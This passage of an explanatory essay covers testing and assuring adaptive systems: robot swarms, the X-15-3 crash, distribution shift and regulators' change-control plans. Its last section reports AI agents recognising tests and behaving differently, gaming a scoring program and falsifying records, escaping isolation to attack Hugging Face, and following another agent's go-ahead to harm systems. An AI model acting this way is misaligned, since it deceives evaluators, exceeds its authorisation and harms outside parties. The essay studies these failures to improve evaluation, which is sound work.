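The saving is much smaller than in the worked example, where 50 pairs gave as precise an estimate as 91 real trials. One likely reason is that the example uses a standard error, which gives a reliable interval only when there are enough trials. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials, so they have to be wider. *Sim2Val* (2025) applied control variates, a related way of correcting averages, to automated driving. The correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9, and the paper reports that in one case 138 real samples gave as precise an estimate as 807 would have without simulation. Badithela and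 colleagues warn that when there are few trials, intervals from control variates may miss the true average more often than stated.

The researchers also found a case where no version of SureSim did better than real trials alone. The second control program had started from four positions, one of them difficult. When they left out the difficult position, the correlation fell from 0.59 to about −0.05, although the arm and simulator were the same. The arm did well from the other three positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained.

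This result is discouraging for safety, because a system ready for release should succeed almost every time. Designers can expect the correction to help most while the swarm still fails often, and least when they want to confirm that it rarely fails.

Pairing real and simulated runs carefully can raise the correlation between their results. For each real starting position, Badithela and colleagues simulated 20 positions within a 2 cm square around it and averaged the results. They also gave the real and simulated control programs the same random numbers. The warehouse designers could simulate each real run many times with slightly different starting positions, which would show whether a situation is prone to jams even if no single simulation reproduces the real run.

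### What the corrected estimate leaves out

The designers must run the real trials in the conditions in which the swarm will work. If they run their 50 pairs on a quiet Sunday, the correction applies to quiet Sundays and may be far too small for the week before Christmas. *Physical AI* recommends targeted trials where the simulator seems doubtful, but these are not a random sample, so the designers can't simply add them to the 50 pairs.

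Even SureSim's experiment met the condition only approximately. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they took the additional simulated objects from an existing library and removed those unlike anything in the real set. If the library's objects were easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimate would be too high, and the confidence interval would not account for this error.

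The swarm must also stay the same, because the correction measures the difference between one version of the software and its simulated copy. If the designers repair a fault or the robots revise their rules, the old pairs of simulated and real results come from an earlier version of the swarm.

The estimate is also an average, so it gives little information about rare harm. If none of the 50 real runs contains a harmful collision, the zero-failure bound still allows such collisions in almost 6 per cent of runs. If the 50 simulated copies contain no collision either, every difference is zero, so the correction and its calculated standard error are also zero. The formula then returns the simulator's own collision rate with a tiny margin of error, although the designers have learned nothing about whether the simulator reproduces collisions correctly. SureSim's intervals avoid this false precision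 only because they remain wide.

Designers can partly overcome this problem by comparing events more frequent than harm, such as emergency stops or robots passing within 20 cm of each other. Fifty pairs may be enough to show that the simulator produces far too few near misses, which is a strong reason to distrust its collision rate. Agreement on near misses is weaker evidence that the collision rate is right, because a collision may depend on something that near misses do not involve, such as a failing brake.

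### Staged field trials

Ligot and Birattari expect that better predictions from simulation will considerably reduce the number of tests on physical robots but never replace them. Designers can limit the danger of those tests by exposing the swarm to real conditions in stages. Each stage tests both the robots and the designers' prediction for that stage. A plan for the warehouse might look like this.

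| Stage | Conditions | What it must show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test hall, top speed 0.25 m/s, no people | The simulator predicts the frequency of jams and emergency stops, after a measured correction |
| 2 | Test hall, full speed, no people | The correction still works at full speed, and every robot stops within the distance assumed in the proofs |
| 3 | Real warehouse at night, no people | The results on the real floor, with real orders, match the prediction from stage 2 |
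| 4 | Real warehouse, a few trained staff, engineers ready to stop the swarm | Robots detect and avoid people as predicted, and staff do not cause situations missing from the simulator |
| 5 | Normal work for a limited period | Jams, stops and near misses stay within the predicted range, and harmful collisions within the agreed limit |

The designers should write down each prediction before the stage begins, or they may find reasons afterwards to call any result a success. Suppose the corrected simulation predicts emergency stops in 40 of 100 night runs. Chance would typically shift the count by about five runs, and the estimate has an uncertainty of 0.048, which is also about five runs. Together these combine to a standard error of about seven runs. If 45 runs contain a stop, the prediction has held. If 60 do, the real warehouse probably differs from the simulator in some way that matters,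 and the designers should find out how before they let people in.

They should also stop if a new kind of failure appears, even if the total is acceptable. For example, two robots' lifting platforms may catch on each other and cause only one jam in 100 runs, but if the simulator does not model the platforms, its collision figures omit all such contacts.

Changing one condition at a time makes the results easier to interpret. If the designers added people, full speed and the real floor at once and the prediction failed, they would not know which change was responsible. They also need new pairs of simulated and real results after each change, because a correction from an uncrowded hall may not apply in a busy delivery area.

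A count of runs without harm does not by itself justify moving to a longer stage. After n clean runs, the zero-failure bound on the rate of harmful collisions is about 3/n, so the evidence is consistent with an average of up to 3m/n harmful collisions in a next stage of m runs. After 300 clean runs, a stage of 3,000 runs could bring up to 30 collisions on average. Keeping that average to at most one would limit the next stage to 100 runs, so the stages could never get longer.

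The designers therefore need other grounds for each extension. In the first stage, the speed limit keeps collisions between robots mild. Later they can rely on a proven stopping distance, a runtime monitor whose coverage they have tested with deliberate faults, or long experience with similar robots. A stage can show that these grounds still hold in the new conditions, for instance that the brakes work as well on the warehouse floor as in the test hall. If a stage leads to a software change, the designers have to decide which earlier results still apply. They have to test the swarm in the hall again after adding a give-way rule, but not after adding a label to the operator's screen.

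## Whether test results stay valid once the system adapts and interacts

Staged trials can show that the warehouse swarm is safe enough on the day of release, when its failure rate is r_0. The rate can then drift to r_t because the robots learn, the warehouse and its staff change or react to the robots, or the owner adds more robots or a different kind.

Testers cannot establish safety by examining these changes separately, because changes that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose the robots start braking 1.5 m from a stationary box and gradually learn to wait until they are 0.8 m away. This is safe on a dry floor, where they need 0.66 m to stop from top speed. A wet floor that halves their braking rate raises the stopping distance to 1.16 m, which is safe if they still brake at 1.5 m. But a robot that waits until 0.8 m on the wet floor hits the box at 1.2 m/s.

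### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15-3, one of three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft flown between 1959 and 1968, had an adaptive controller that changed its own gains in flight. A gain sets how far the controller moves the tail surfaces to correct a given error. In thin air the surfaces have little effect, so the gain has to be high, but the same gain in dense air makes the aircraft oscillate. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised the gain until a slight oscillation appeared, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. Its designers therefore did not need to know the aerodynamics accurately.

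Engineers tested the X-15's controller thoroughly before it first flew. They studied it on analog computers, flew a similar system in an F-101 fighter, and connected the hardware to a simulator with a full-size working copy of the X-15's controls. In the simulator, they found that the X-15's linkages had much more play than the F-101's. The play absorbed small movements, so the gains drifted above the stable limit and the pilot's stick began to shake. The engineers corrected this. They also varied the simulated aircraft's stability so widely that nobody could have flown it unaided, and with the controller it still handled acceptably. After seven acceptance flights, the controller had met its whole specification.

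In later flights the gains often differed from the ideal value, usually without the pilot noticing, but on two flights the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll. Pitch and roll depended on the same tail surfaces, which could turn no faster than 26 degrees a second. A large or rapid command could saturate the electronics, and the saturated signal masked the oscillation that should have brought the gain down. The gain then rose past the stable limit, causing a self-sustaining oscillation.

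The X-15-3 crashed on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident in which a crew was lost on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) traces the crash to the motor of an experimental probe, which began arcing a minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment because they did not consider it critical to flight. The aircraft drifted sideways and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin, but seven seconds later the adaptive controller began driving the tail surfaces back and forth at full speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

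In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and its controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, spun and dived, while the controller's gains oscillated. The researchers then replaced the controller with a modern adaptive one that has a proof of stability. The new controller adapts to the difference between the aircraft's motion and that of a reference model, after subtracting the part caused by a surface reaching its limit. This addresses the weakness of the original controller, which could adjust its gains wrongly when a signal was saturated. With the new controller and the same simulated fault, the aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre.

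They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, which goes well beyond their evidence. They had no flight recordings, they chose the 80 per cent loss themselves, and their simulated aircraft did not recover from its spin, although the real one did. The equations in their proof limit how far a control surface can move but not how fast, and the 1967 oscillation reached both limits. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, were more cautious and wrote that the interplay of aircraft and controller "might have led" to the crash. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data. They attribute the loss to electrical, control and instrument failures that also misled the pilot, and a proof about the controller alone would not cover the instruments.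 Barshi and colleagues add that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the controller off.

Even without the two brief losses of control, the 64 earlier flights would have been weak evidence of safety. A run of 64 clean flights is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 4.6 per cent per flight, by the zero-failure bound. The adaptation also made the hardware look more reliable than it was. NASA reported that pilots generally did not notice failed electronic components, partly because the gains compensated for them. A learning swarm could similarly keep delivering on time while its motors wear out, so engineers need to record how far the robots have adapted as well as how well they perform.

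### Drivers who react and crowds that grow

Antilock brakes show how people's reactions can cancel a benefit measured in tests. The brakes prevent the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. In the 1980s Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared Munich taxis with and without them over three years. The taxis with antilock brakes had no fewer accidents, and observers found that their drivers took sharper turns and kept to their lanes less accurately. The brakes worked as they had in tests, but riskier driving offset the benefit. Drivers outside this taxi fleet may react differently, but a brake test without ordinary drivers in ordinary traffic could not have revealed the reaction.

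The number of interacting parts can matter just as much. London's Millennium footbridge opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed from side to side under the crowd. Engineers then sent increasingly large groups across it. The test span hardly moved with about 150 people on it, but the sway grew rapidly soon after the number passed 160. *Crowd Synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz and colleagues, 2005) explains the sway with a model in which people adjust their steps when the ground sways, and their adjusted steps push the bridge further.

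In a simple version of such a model, each walker cancels a fixed amount k of the bridge's damping c. With N walkers, a small sway dies out if Nk < c and grows if Nk > c. If the critical number is 160, testers who measured only the size of the sway with 50, 100 and 150 walkers would have had little warning. If they had instead pushed the bridge and timed how quickly the movement died away, they would have found 69, 38 and 6 per cent of the damping left, and could have predicted the threshold. The warehouse designers could similarly stop two robots on purpose and time how long the queue takes to clear with 10, 15 and 20 robots, but this helps only if they have thought of the right disturbance.

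### Bounds when conditions shift

Mathematics can limit the harm from a change of conditions if someone can say how large the change is. Suppose the robots' rules stay fixed, so that each situation has the same chance of a collision as before, and only the frequency of situations changes. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any set of situations. Then

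r_t ≤ r_0 + δ.

If the tested collision rate is 1 in 1,000 and a new shelf layout shifts 2 per cent of the probability to other situations, the bound is 0.021, or 21 times the tested rate, because every one of those situations could lead to a collision. Measuring how much more common each situation becomes can give a tighter bound. If no situation becomes more than w times as common as it was in the tests, then r_t ≤ w r_0. For example, if crowded runs go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and nothing else becomes ten times as common, the collision rate is at most ten times the tested rate. But w is infinite if the new layout produces a situation that could never occur in the tests.

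Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, derived a bound of this kind for programs that learn to classify data:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the error rate of a program h on the source data, such as the test data, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the target data, which it receives in use. The distance d measures only differences that programs of the same type could detect. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single program of that type could achieve on both sets of data. It is large if the right answers have changed, for instance if a colour that once marked fragile goods now marks heavy ones.

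Offline data cannot supply d or λ, because both depend on data from later use. After release, engineers can estimate d without waiting for accidents by training a program to tell test records from operating records. The closer its error rate is to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, the smaller d is. Safety requires an extremely precise estimate. To support ½d = 0.001, the error rate must be 49.95 per cent, and measuring it with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points takes about a million records. To estimate λ, engineers also need the correct answers for the operating records. Engineers can therefore use such a bound as a warning that their old results may no longer apply, but it gives no limit on future shifts.

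### When deployment moves the data

A system can itself cause the shift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict, and what happens when designers repeatedly retrain a system on the data its last version produced.

In the warehouse, suppose the designers set aside a share c of the robots' capacity for urgent goods. In the trials there was no such capacity, and the staff marked 5 per cent of items as urgent. The more capacity the designers reserve, the faster urgent goods arrive, and the more items the staff mark. Let the marked share be

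u = 0.05 + sc

where s is the sensitivity of the staff to the system. The designers start with c = 0.05 and set it at each revision to the share they last observed. If s = 0.5, the share goes from 5 to 7.5 and 8.75 per cent and settles at 10 per cent, twice what the trials covered. If s = 1.2, it rises to 11, 18 and 27 per cent and keeps climbing until, after eight revisions, every item is urgent.

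Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining settles if the sensitivity is less than γ/β. Here γ measures how sharply the loss (the penalty for errors) curves around its minimum, and β measures how strongly a change in the data or the settings can alter the loss's slope. With squared error in the warehouse example, γ/β is 1, so retraining settles when s is less than 1.

The point where the system settles is stable, meaning that retraining no longer changes it, but it is not necessarily safe. At 10 per cent urgent goods, twice as many robots may hurry towards the same corner of the delivery area, so the designers have to test that case separately. They also cannot obtain s from the trials. To measure it, they have to release the system, or release two versions to different warehouses, and compare what people do.

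### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Suppose a warehouse uses robots from two makers, A and B. When two of maker A's robots meet head-on in an aisle, each moves to its own right and they pass. Maker B's robots each move to their own left and also pass. But when an A robot meets a B robot, both move to the same side of the aisle because they are facing each other, and they block each other or collide. Each maker could test only its own robots for years without seeing this happen.

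The 20 robots form 190 pairs, of which 45 consist of two A robots, 45 of two B robots and 100 of one of each. Neither maker tested encounters between A and B robots, which make up more than half of the possible pairs. Replacing one robot changes 19 of the 190 pairs.

The fault lies in an unstated assumption. Robot A can pass safely if the other robot moves to its own right, but robot B does not guarantee that. The conditional certificates that Reich and colleagues propose would reveal the mismatch if the makers had written the assumption down.

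In *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018) formally define each agent's environment in a multi-agent system as the outside world combined with all the other agents. So when one robot in a group learns a new rule, the environment of the others changes, and test results for their unchanged rules may no longer apply. Gabor and colleagues also warn that if designers do not plan how agents with different goals should coordinate, the agents will influence each other in ways nobody chose.

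Engineers must also assure the parts of a single adaptive system together. *Challenges in Composing and Decomposing Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Schmerl, Andersson and colleagues, discusses a news website that should answer every request within two seconds. It has one mode for up to 5,000 requests a second and another for 5,000 to 10,000. Engineers can show by analysis and tests that each mode meets the limit, but they must also show that the site changes modes within one second when the load jumps.

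For example, suppose the normal mode can handle exactly 5,000 requests a second and the load jumps from 3,000 to 7,000. Until the site changes modes, the queue grows by 2,000 requests every second. A request that arrives five seconds after the jump has 10,000 others ahead of it and, if the site stays in its normal mode, spends two seconds just waiting in the queue. Both modes passed their tests, but the site still fails to respond as promised because of the delay in switching between them.

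Schmerl and colleagues also consider combining goals. One controller might add a server whenever responses are too slow, while another removes one whenever costs are too high. If three servers are too slow and four are too expensive, the controllers will add and remove the fourth server indefinitely, even though each behaves exactly as described in its own safety case. Someone has to decide which goal takes priority, and the combined safety case needs evidence that the controllers follow that decision.

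*A Testing Scheme for Self-Adaptive Software Systems with Architectural Runtime Models* (Hänsel, Vogel and Giese, 2018) proposes testing the adaptation process in stages. The process observes the system, works out what is wrong, plans a repair and carries it out. Testers first try these steps individually where they can, then in combination, and then over long sequences in a simulation, because some faults appear only after earlier adaptations have accumulated. Combining steps can hide a fault. If the last step fails to restart a component and the first fails to notice that it is missing, the records show no fault. Hänsel and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely and expect repeated tests with different inputs to expose it.

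### Retesting every version

If the robots' rules change in distinct versions, designers can test each one before installing it. Each test has a small chance of passing an unsafe version, so the risk that at least one passes grows with each unsafe version tested. If a test passed unsafe versions 5 per cent of the time and 50 unsafe versions were tested, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

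Designers can prevent this by fixing a total budget α for wrong passes and spending a shrinking part of it on each update. For update k they allow

α_k = α · 6/(π²k²)

The fractions 6/(π²k²) sum to 1 across all k, so the chance of ever passing an unsafe version is at most α, however many updates there are. This holds even if the test results depend on each other, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

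A version passes if it completes all its runs without a harmful collision. The table gives the number of runs for α = 0.05 and a target rate of 1 in 1,000. The last column shows the chance that a good version, with a tenth of the permitted failure rate, passes.

| Update | Chance of a wrong pass allowed | Clean runs needed | Chance that a good version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test, no budget | 5 per cent | 2,995 | 74 per cent |
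| 1st | 3.0 per cent | 3,492 | 71 per cent |
| 10th | 0.030 per cent | 8,095 | 45 per cent |
| 50th | 0.0012 per cent | 11,312 | 32 per cent |
| 100th | 0.0003 per cent | 12,698 | 28 per cent |

The number of runs grows slowly, with the logarithm of k. The 50th test would take 65 days with real robots or about an hour and a half in a simulator 1,000 times faster than real time. The more serious problem is that most good updates fail the test. Designers can reduce these failures by using a longer test that allows a few failed runs. If they know in advance that there will be exactly 50 updates, they can also give each an equal share of the budget, so that every test needs only about 6,900 runs.

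Each test needs fresh, randomly chosen runs. If the designers reuse the same 11,312 simulated situations and keep changing the rules until all of them pass, they have fitted the rules to the test, and the calculation no longer applies. The budget covers errors due to chance but not errors in the simulator.

### Adaptation without versions

This scheme fails when the robots adjust their rules continuously, because no version lasts long enough to test. If the swarm changes after every 500-second run, it will have changed 11 times by the end of a simulated test of an hour and a half, so the result will apply to rules that the robots no longer follow. The designers also cannot combine real runs from different days, because each run tested a different swarm.

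One remedy is to create versions artificially. The robots can collect experience all day but keep yesterday's rules until a new set passes its test overnight. This gives up some adaptability, as freezing the rules at release does, but only for a day at a time. Another remedy is to prove that every rule within certain limits is safe, as with the give-way distance.

Designers can also test the whole learning process. In each run, they start the simulated swarm with its initial rules, let it learn for a simulated month and record whether any harmful collision occurred. If 2,995 runs have no harmful collision, the zero-failure bound supports the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulated months contains one. A thousand computers, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, could complete these runs in a little over two hours. But the simulator must now reproduce a whole month of floor wear,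 staff reactions and what the robots learn from both. A small error on the first day may lead the simulated robots to learn different rules from the real ones, and the behaviour of the two swarms may then diverge further.

### Updates that must beat the old rules

Safe policy improvement has a more modest goal for updates, that new rules should do no worse than the current ones. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) use records collected under the old rules to estimate how new ones would have performed. Their method proposes an update only if it can predict with a chosen confidence that performance will exceed a given level. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

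The estimate uses the same kind of weighting as importance sampling. Suppose a robot that meets another now gives way 90 per cent of the time and goes first 10 per cent of the time, but would do each half the time under the new rule. A recorded encounter in which the robot went first then counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and one in which it gave way counts 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. The weights multiply across the encounters in a run, so a run in which the robot went first all ten times would count almost ten million times, and that one rare record could determine the whole result. The method therefore works best for small changes and short tasks, and it cannot assess an action that the robots never took under the old rules.

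*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes a method in which the new rules copy the old ones wherever the records contain too few examples of an action in a given situation. For example, the robots may change how they behave in busy aisles but keep the designers' original behaviour near the fire exit, which they seldom visit.

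In this work, "safe" refers to average performance. An update that increases the goods delivered by 5 per cent but causes one more serious collision a year could easily count as an improvement, unless the score penalises collisions heavily and the records contain enough of them. The methods also assume that the surroundings will respond as they did before, which is doubtful when 19 other robots update their rules at the same time.

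### Tests that evolve with the system

Old tests can also become too easy or irrelevant. If the robots learn to use a side aisle that was unused at release, the original scenarios may contain no traffic there. Gabor and colleagues claim that every part of testing has to become adaptive too, or the tests may miss the system's new behaviour. They propose "scenario coevolution", in which a pool of test scenarios develops alongside the system and in competition with it. People can add scenarios, and so can a program that searches for situations the current rules handle badly.

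Their definitions also give a criterion for progress. Each scenario combines an environment with a goal, such as a blocked aisle and the requirement that no robot stands still for more than two minutes. A new version of the system is at least as adaptive as the old one only if it meets every set of goals the old one met. By this standard, robots that learn to deliver faster but can no longer cope with a blocked aisle have not adapted successfully. Designers therefore have to keep the old scenarios when they add new ones. Otherwise the robots could unlearn an early lesson while being tested on a later one.

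An evolving pool of scenarios can reveal faults that a fixed pool would miss, but like any search for failures, it does not bound the failure rate. Designers who want a bound have to run a separate set of random tests in which situations appear in the same proportions as in operating records.

### Changes approved in advance

Regulators have traditionally approved a finished product and required a new review after important changes, which works poorly for a system that changes every month. In the United States, a December 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

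The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan for changes have three parts. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks, including their combined effect. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners. The plan would state which data the maker will use and what accuracy the new version must reach before release. Changes may be automatic, but they must be specific enough for the maker to verify, so the plan cannot allow open-ended learning.

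The European Union's AI Act similarly requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before release and another after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15(4) also requires providers of such systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This duty addresses the kind of problem that Perdomo and colleagues studied, but the article sets no numerical limit. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

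Providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, so "determined in advance" need not mean that an outside body has examined the plan. The FDA does review each plan, but it has to judge the test procedure before anyone knows what the later versions will look like. Neither the Act nor the FDA requires an error budget across updates, although a manufacturer could include one in its plan.

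A plan for the warehouse might allow the robots to learn any give-way distance within proven limits, require a new test for each overnight version, and exclude any increase in the number of robots. It would cover only the changes that the people who wrote it expected to matter. On the X-15-3, managers judged that the wingtip probe could not affect the flight, and a plan based on that judgement would have allowed the probe to be used without testing.

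## AI agents tested in isolation and then put to use

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) with software that lets its output run programs, search the web or send messages. Its behaviour depends on what it reads, so changes in that behaviour are hard to plan for. The designers of the warehouse swarm can set limits on a learned give-way distance, but nobody can list the messages an agent will receive or predict what it will do after each one.

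### How agents adapt and organise themselves

Developers finish training a model before they release it, so in one sense an agent follows the same rules in use as in the tests. But its response also depends on its context, which is all the instructions, messages and results accumulated during the task. An agent that has failed twenty times may react to a locked file differently from one that has just started. If the agent saves notes and reads them later, what happened in one task can also affect how it responds in later ones.

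An agent is therefore adaptive in the narrow sense if it is judged by how it responds to the latest message. If a tester instead treats the whole context as the input, the rules are fixed, but there are far too many inputs to test. Even a 100-word context drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, though most are nonsense.

Developers also replace their models and build new products around them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September with a safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On 29 September the company added an appendix about always-on agents that use the same model. Tests of the model on short tasks may reveal little about an agent that runs continuously.

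Agents can organise themselves too. OpenAI lets some of its agents delegate work to each other, but in July 2026, agents it meant to keep apart began dividing up work without anyone telling them to.

Testing a software agent doesn't require an accurate simulation of wheels or brakes, and developers can test exactly the model that customers will use. But unlike a warehouse robot, an agent can interfere with the test. It can search for the answers, alter the record of what it did, or recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of models' hacking skills.

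### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators often measure it by searching the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, for remarks about being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental training run. A year later Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra and 27.7 per cent from the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort the figure was 50.6 per cent.

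A model may also recognise a test without saying so. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judge whether they came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each group of ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests. While taking the tests, it had mentioned a safety evaluation much less often. Such remarks were most common in tests for scheming, where they appeared in 26.8 per cent of cases.

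The zero-failure bound assumes that test runs are a sample of the behaviour in use. This assumption fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Let f be its failure rate when it treats a situation as real, and g its failure rate when it treats the situation as a test. If it treats a share q_test of the tests and a share q_use of real tasks as tests, then

rate in use − rate in tests = (q_test − q_use)(f − g)

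Suppose a model fails in 1 per cent of the situations it treats as real and in none that it treats as tests. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real tasks for tests, evaluators will measure a failure rate of 0.01 per cent. The rate in use will be 0.95 per cent, or 95 times as high. Running more tests would make the measured rate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

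A model can also look more dangerous in tests than it is in use, if it takes more risks when it treats its surroundings as simulated. Such a model may also mistake real surroundings for a simulation. According to OpenAI, in earlier incidents models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions.

By the formula, test results carry over if the model treats tests and real tasks as tests equally often, or if it behaves the same way whether or not it treats a task as a test. OpenAI has some evidence on the second condition from recorded tasks that it replayed with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The difference was 57 per cent when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, so Astra's better result did not depend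 on those tasks. The results on the remaining tasks could still have been influenced if a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and the model showed high evaluation awareness. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found to be substantial evidence about the model in either direction. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts, also concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models now distinguish tests from real use more often and evaluators may miss dangerous abilities as a result.

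### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It left out many of the safeguards that protect its released products to find out what the models could do. Each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened instead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

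OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July one of them left a request for help where others could find it, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined the exchange. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent each other over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained limited private data.

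OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies apparently impossible exercises as one cause. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed with each other. The agents looked for ways to deceive the scoring program instead of stopping. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how this program worked. The agents assumed that it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

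The agents divided the work among themselves, and one of them became a coordinator. METR estimated that the coordinator gave out about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. Nobody outside the group had appointed the coordinator, so the group was self-organising in De Wolf and Holvoet's sense even though it had a leader.

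These figures are estimates. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove confidential information from the report. METR wrote that nothing else important was removed without a note in the report. A small part of the agents' communication was missing from the data. The investigators had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material in about 1,300 very long transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record.

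### Isolation as an assumption

OpenAI had tested the barriers around these agents before relying on them, but the agents found flaws nobody had known about. In Rushby's terms, the claim that the tests were safe depended on the assumption that the agents were isolated, and engineers needed to check that assumption while the tests were running.

Warning signs had appeared by late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and gaining access to the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already monitored many agents' chains of thought, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But it made this check after it knew what to look for, so a new kind of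 failure might still go unnoticed.

Other evaluators have had similar problems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. A configuration error had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. AISI also discovered that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test, which compared seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs.

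Once isolation fails, a test is no longer offline, and people who never agreed to take part bear some of its risk. The results also become harder to use, because runs in which agents share answers are not independent, and 1,200 of them may provide little more evidence about reliability than a few separate runs. Evaluators therefore need to attack their own isolation barriers before a test and monitor them throughout. OpenAI says it is now automating such attacks so that it can run them continuously.

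### From one agent to a group

A group of agents can do things that none of its members could do alone, and METR found that this happened in July. Some agents risked failing their own exercises by running experiments to gather information for the others. A test of a single agent's hacking skill would have underestimated what the group could achieve.

Goals also spread from agent to agent. One agent noted that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. When another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, it treated the message as authorisation and continued. A test of that agent alone might have recorded only its objection. Other agents read the messages, judged the activity to be wrong and left.

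A group also makes rare behaviour more likely to occur somewhere. When OpenAI later tested Astra on exercises similar to those in July, it arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2 per cent of cases. At that rate, 1,200 agents would make an average of 2.4 attempts. If they acted independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be

1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

The July exchange began with one request, and each agent that found the exchange could attract more agents. Developers therefore need to know how an agent responds to contact, as well as how often it initiates contact.

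OpenAI has begun to test how single agents respond to improper instructions. It gave them a browsing task and access to a simulated message board that contained such instructions, including requests for private information. GPT-5.6 Sol used the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. Astra used it in 27 per cent and never followed them. Astra's result is encouraging, but the messages were written in advance, so the test does not show what hundreds of agents would do if they could answer each other. In internal testing, OpenAI had also noticed communication between agents working for the same user in its coding tool, but it says none of its measurements cover this.

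### Failures found before release

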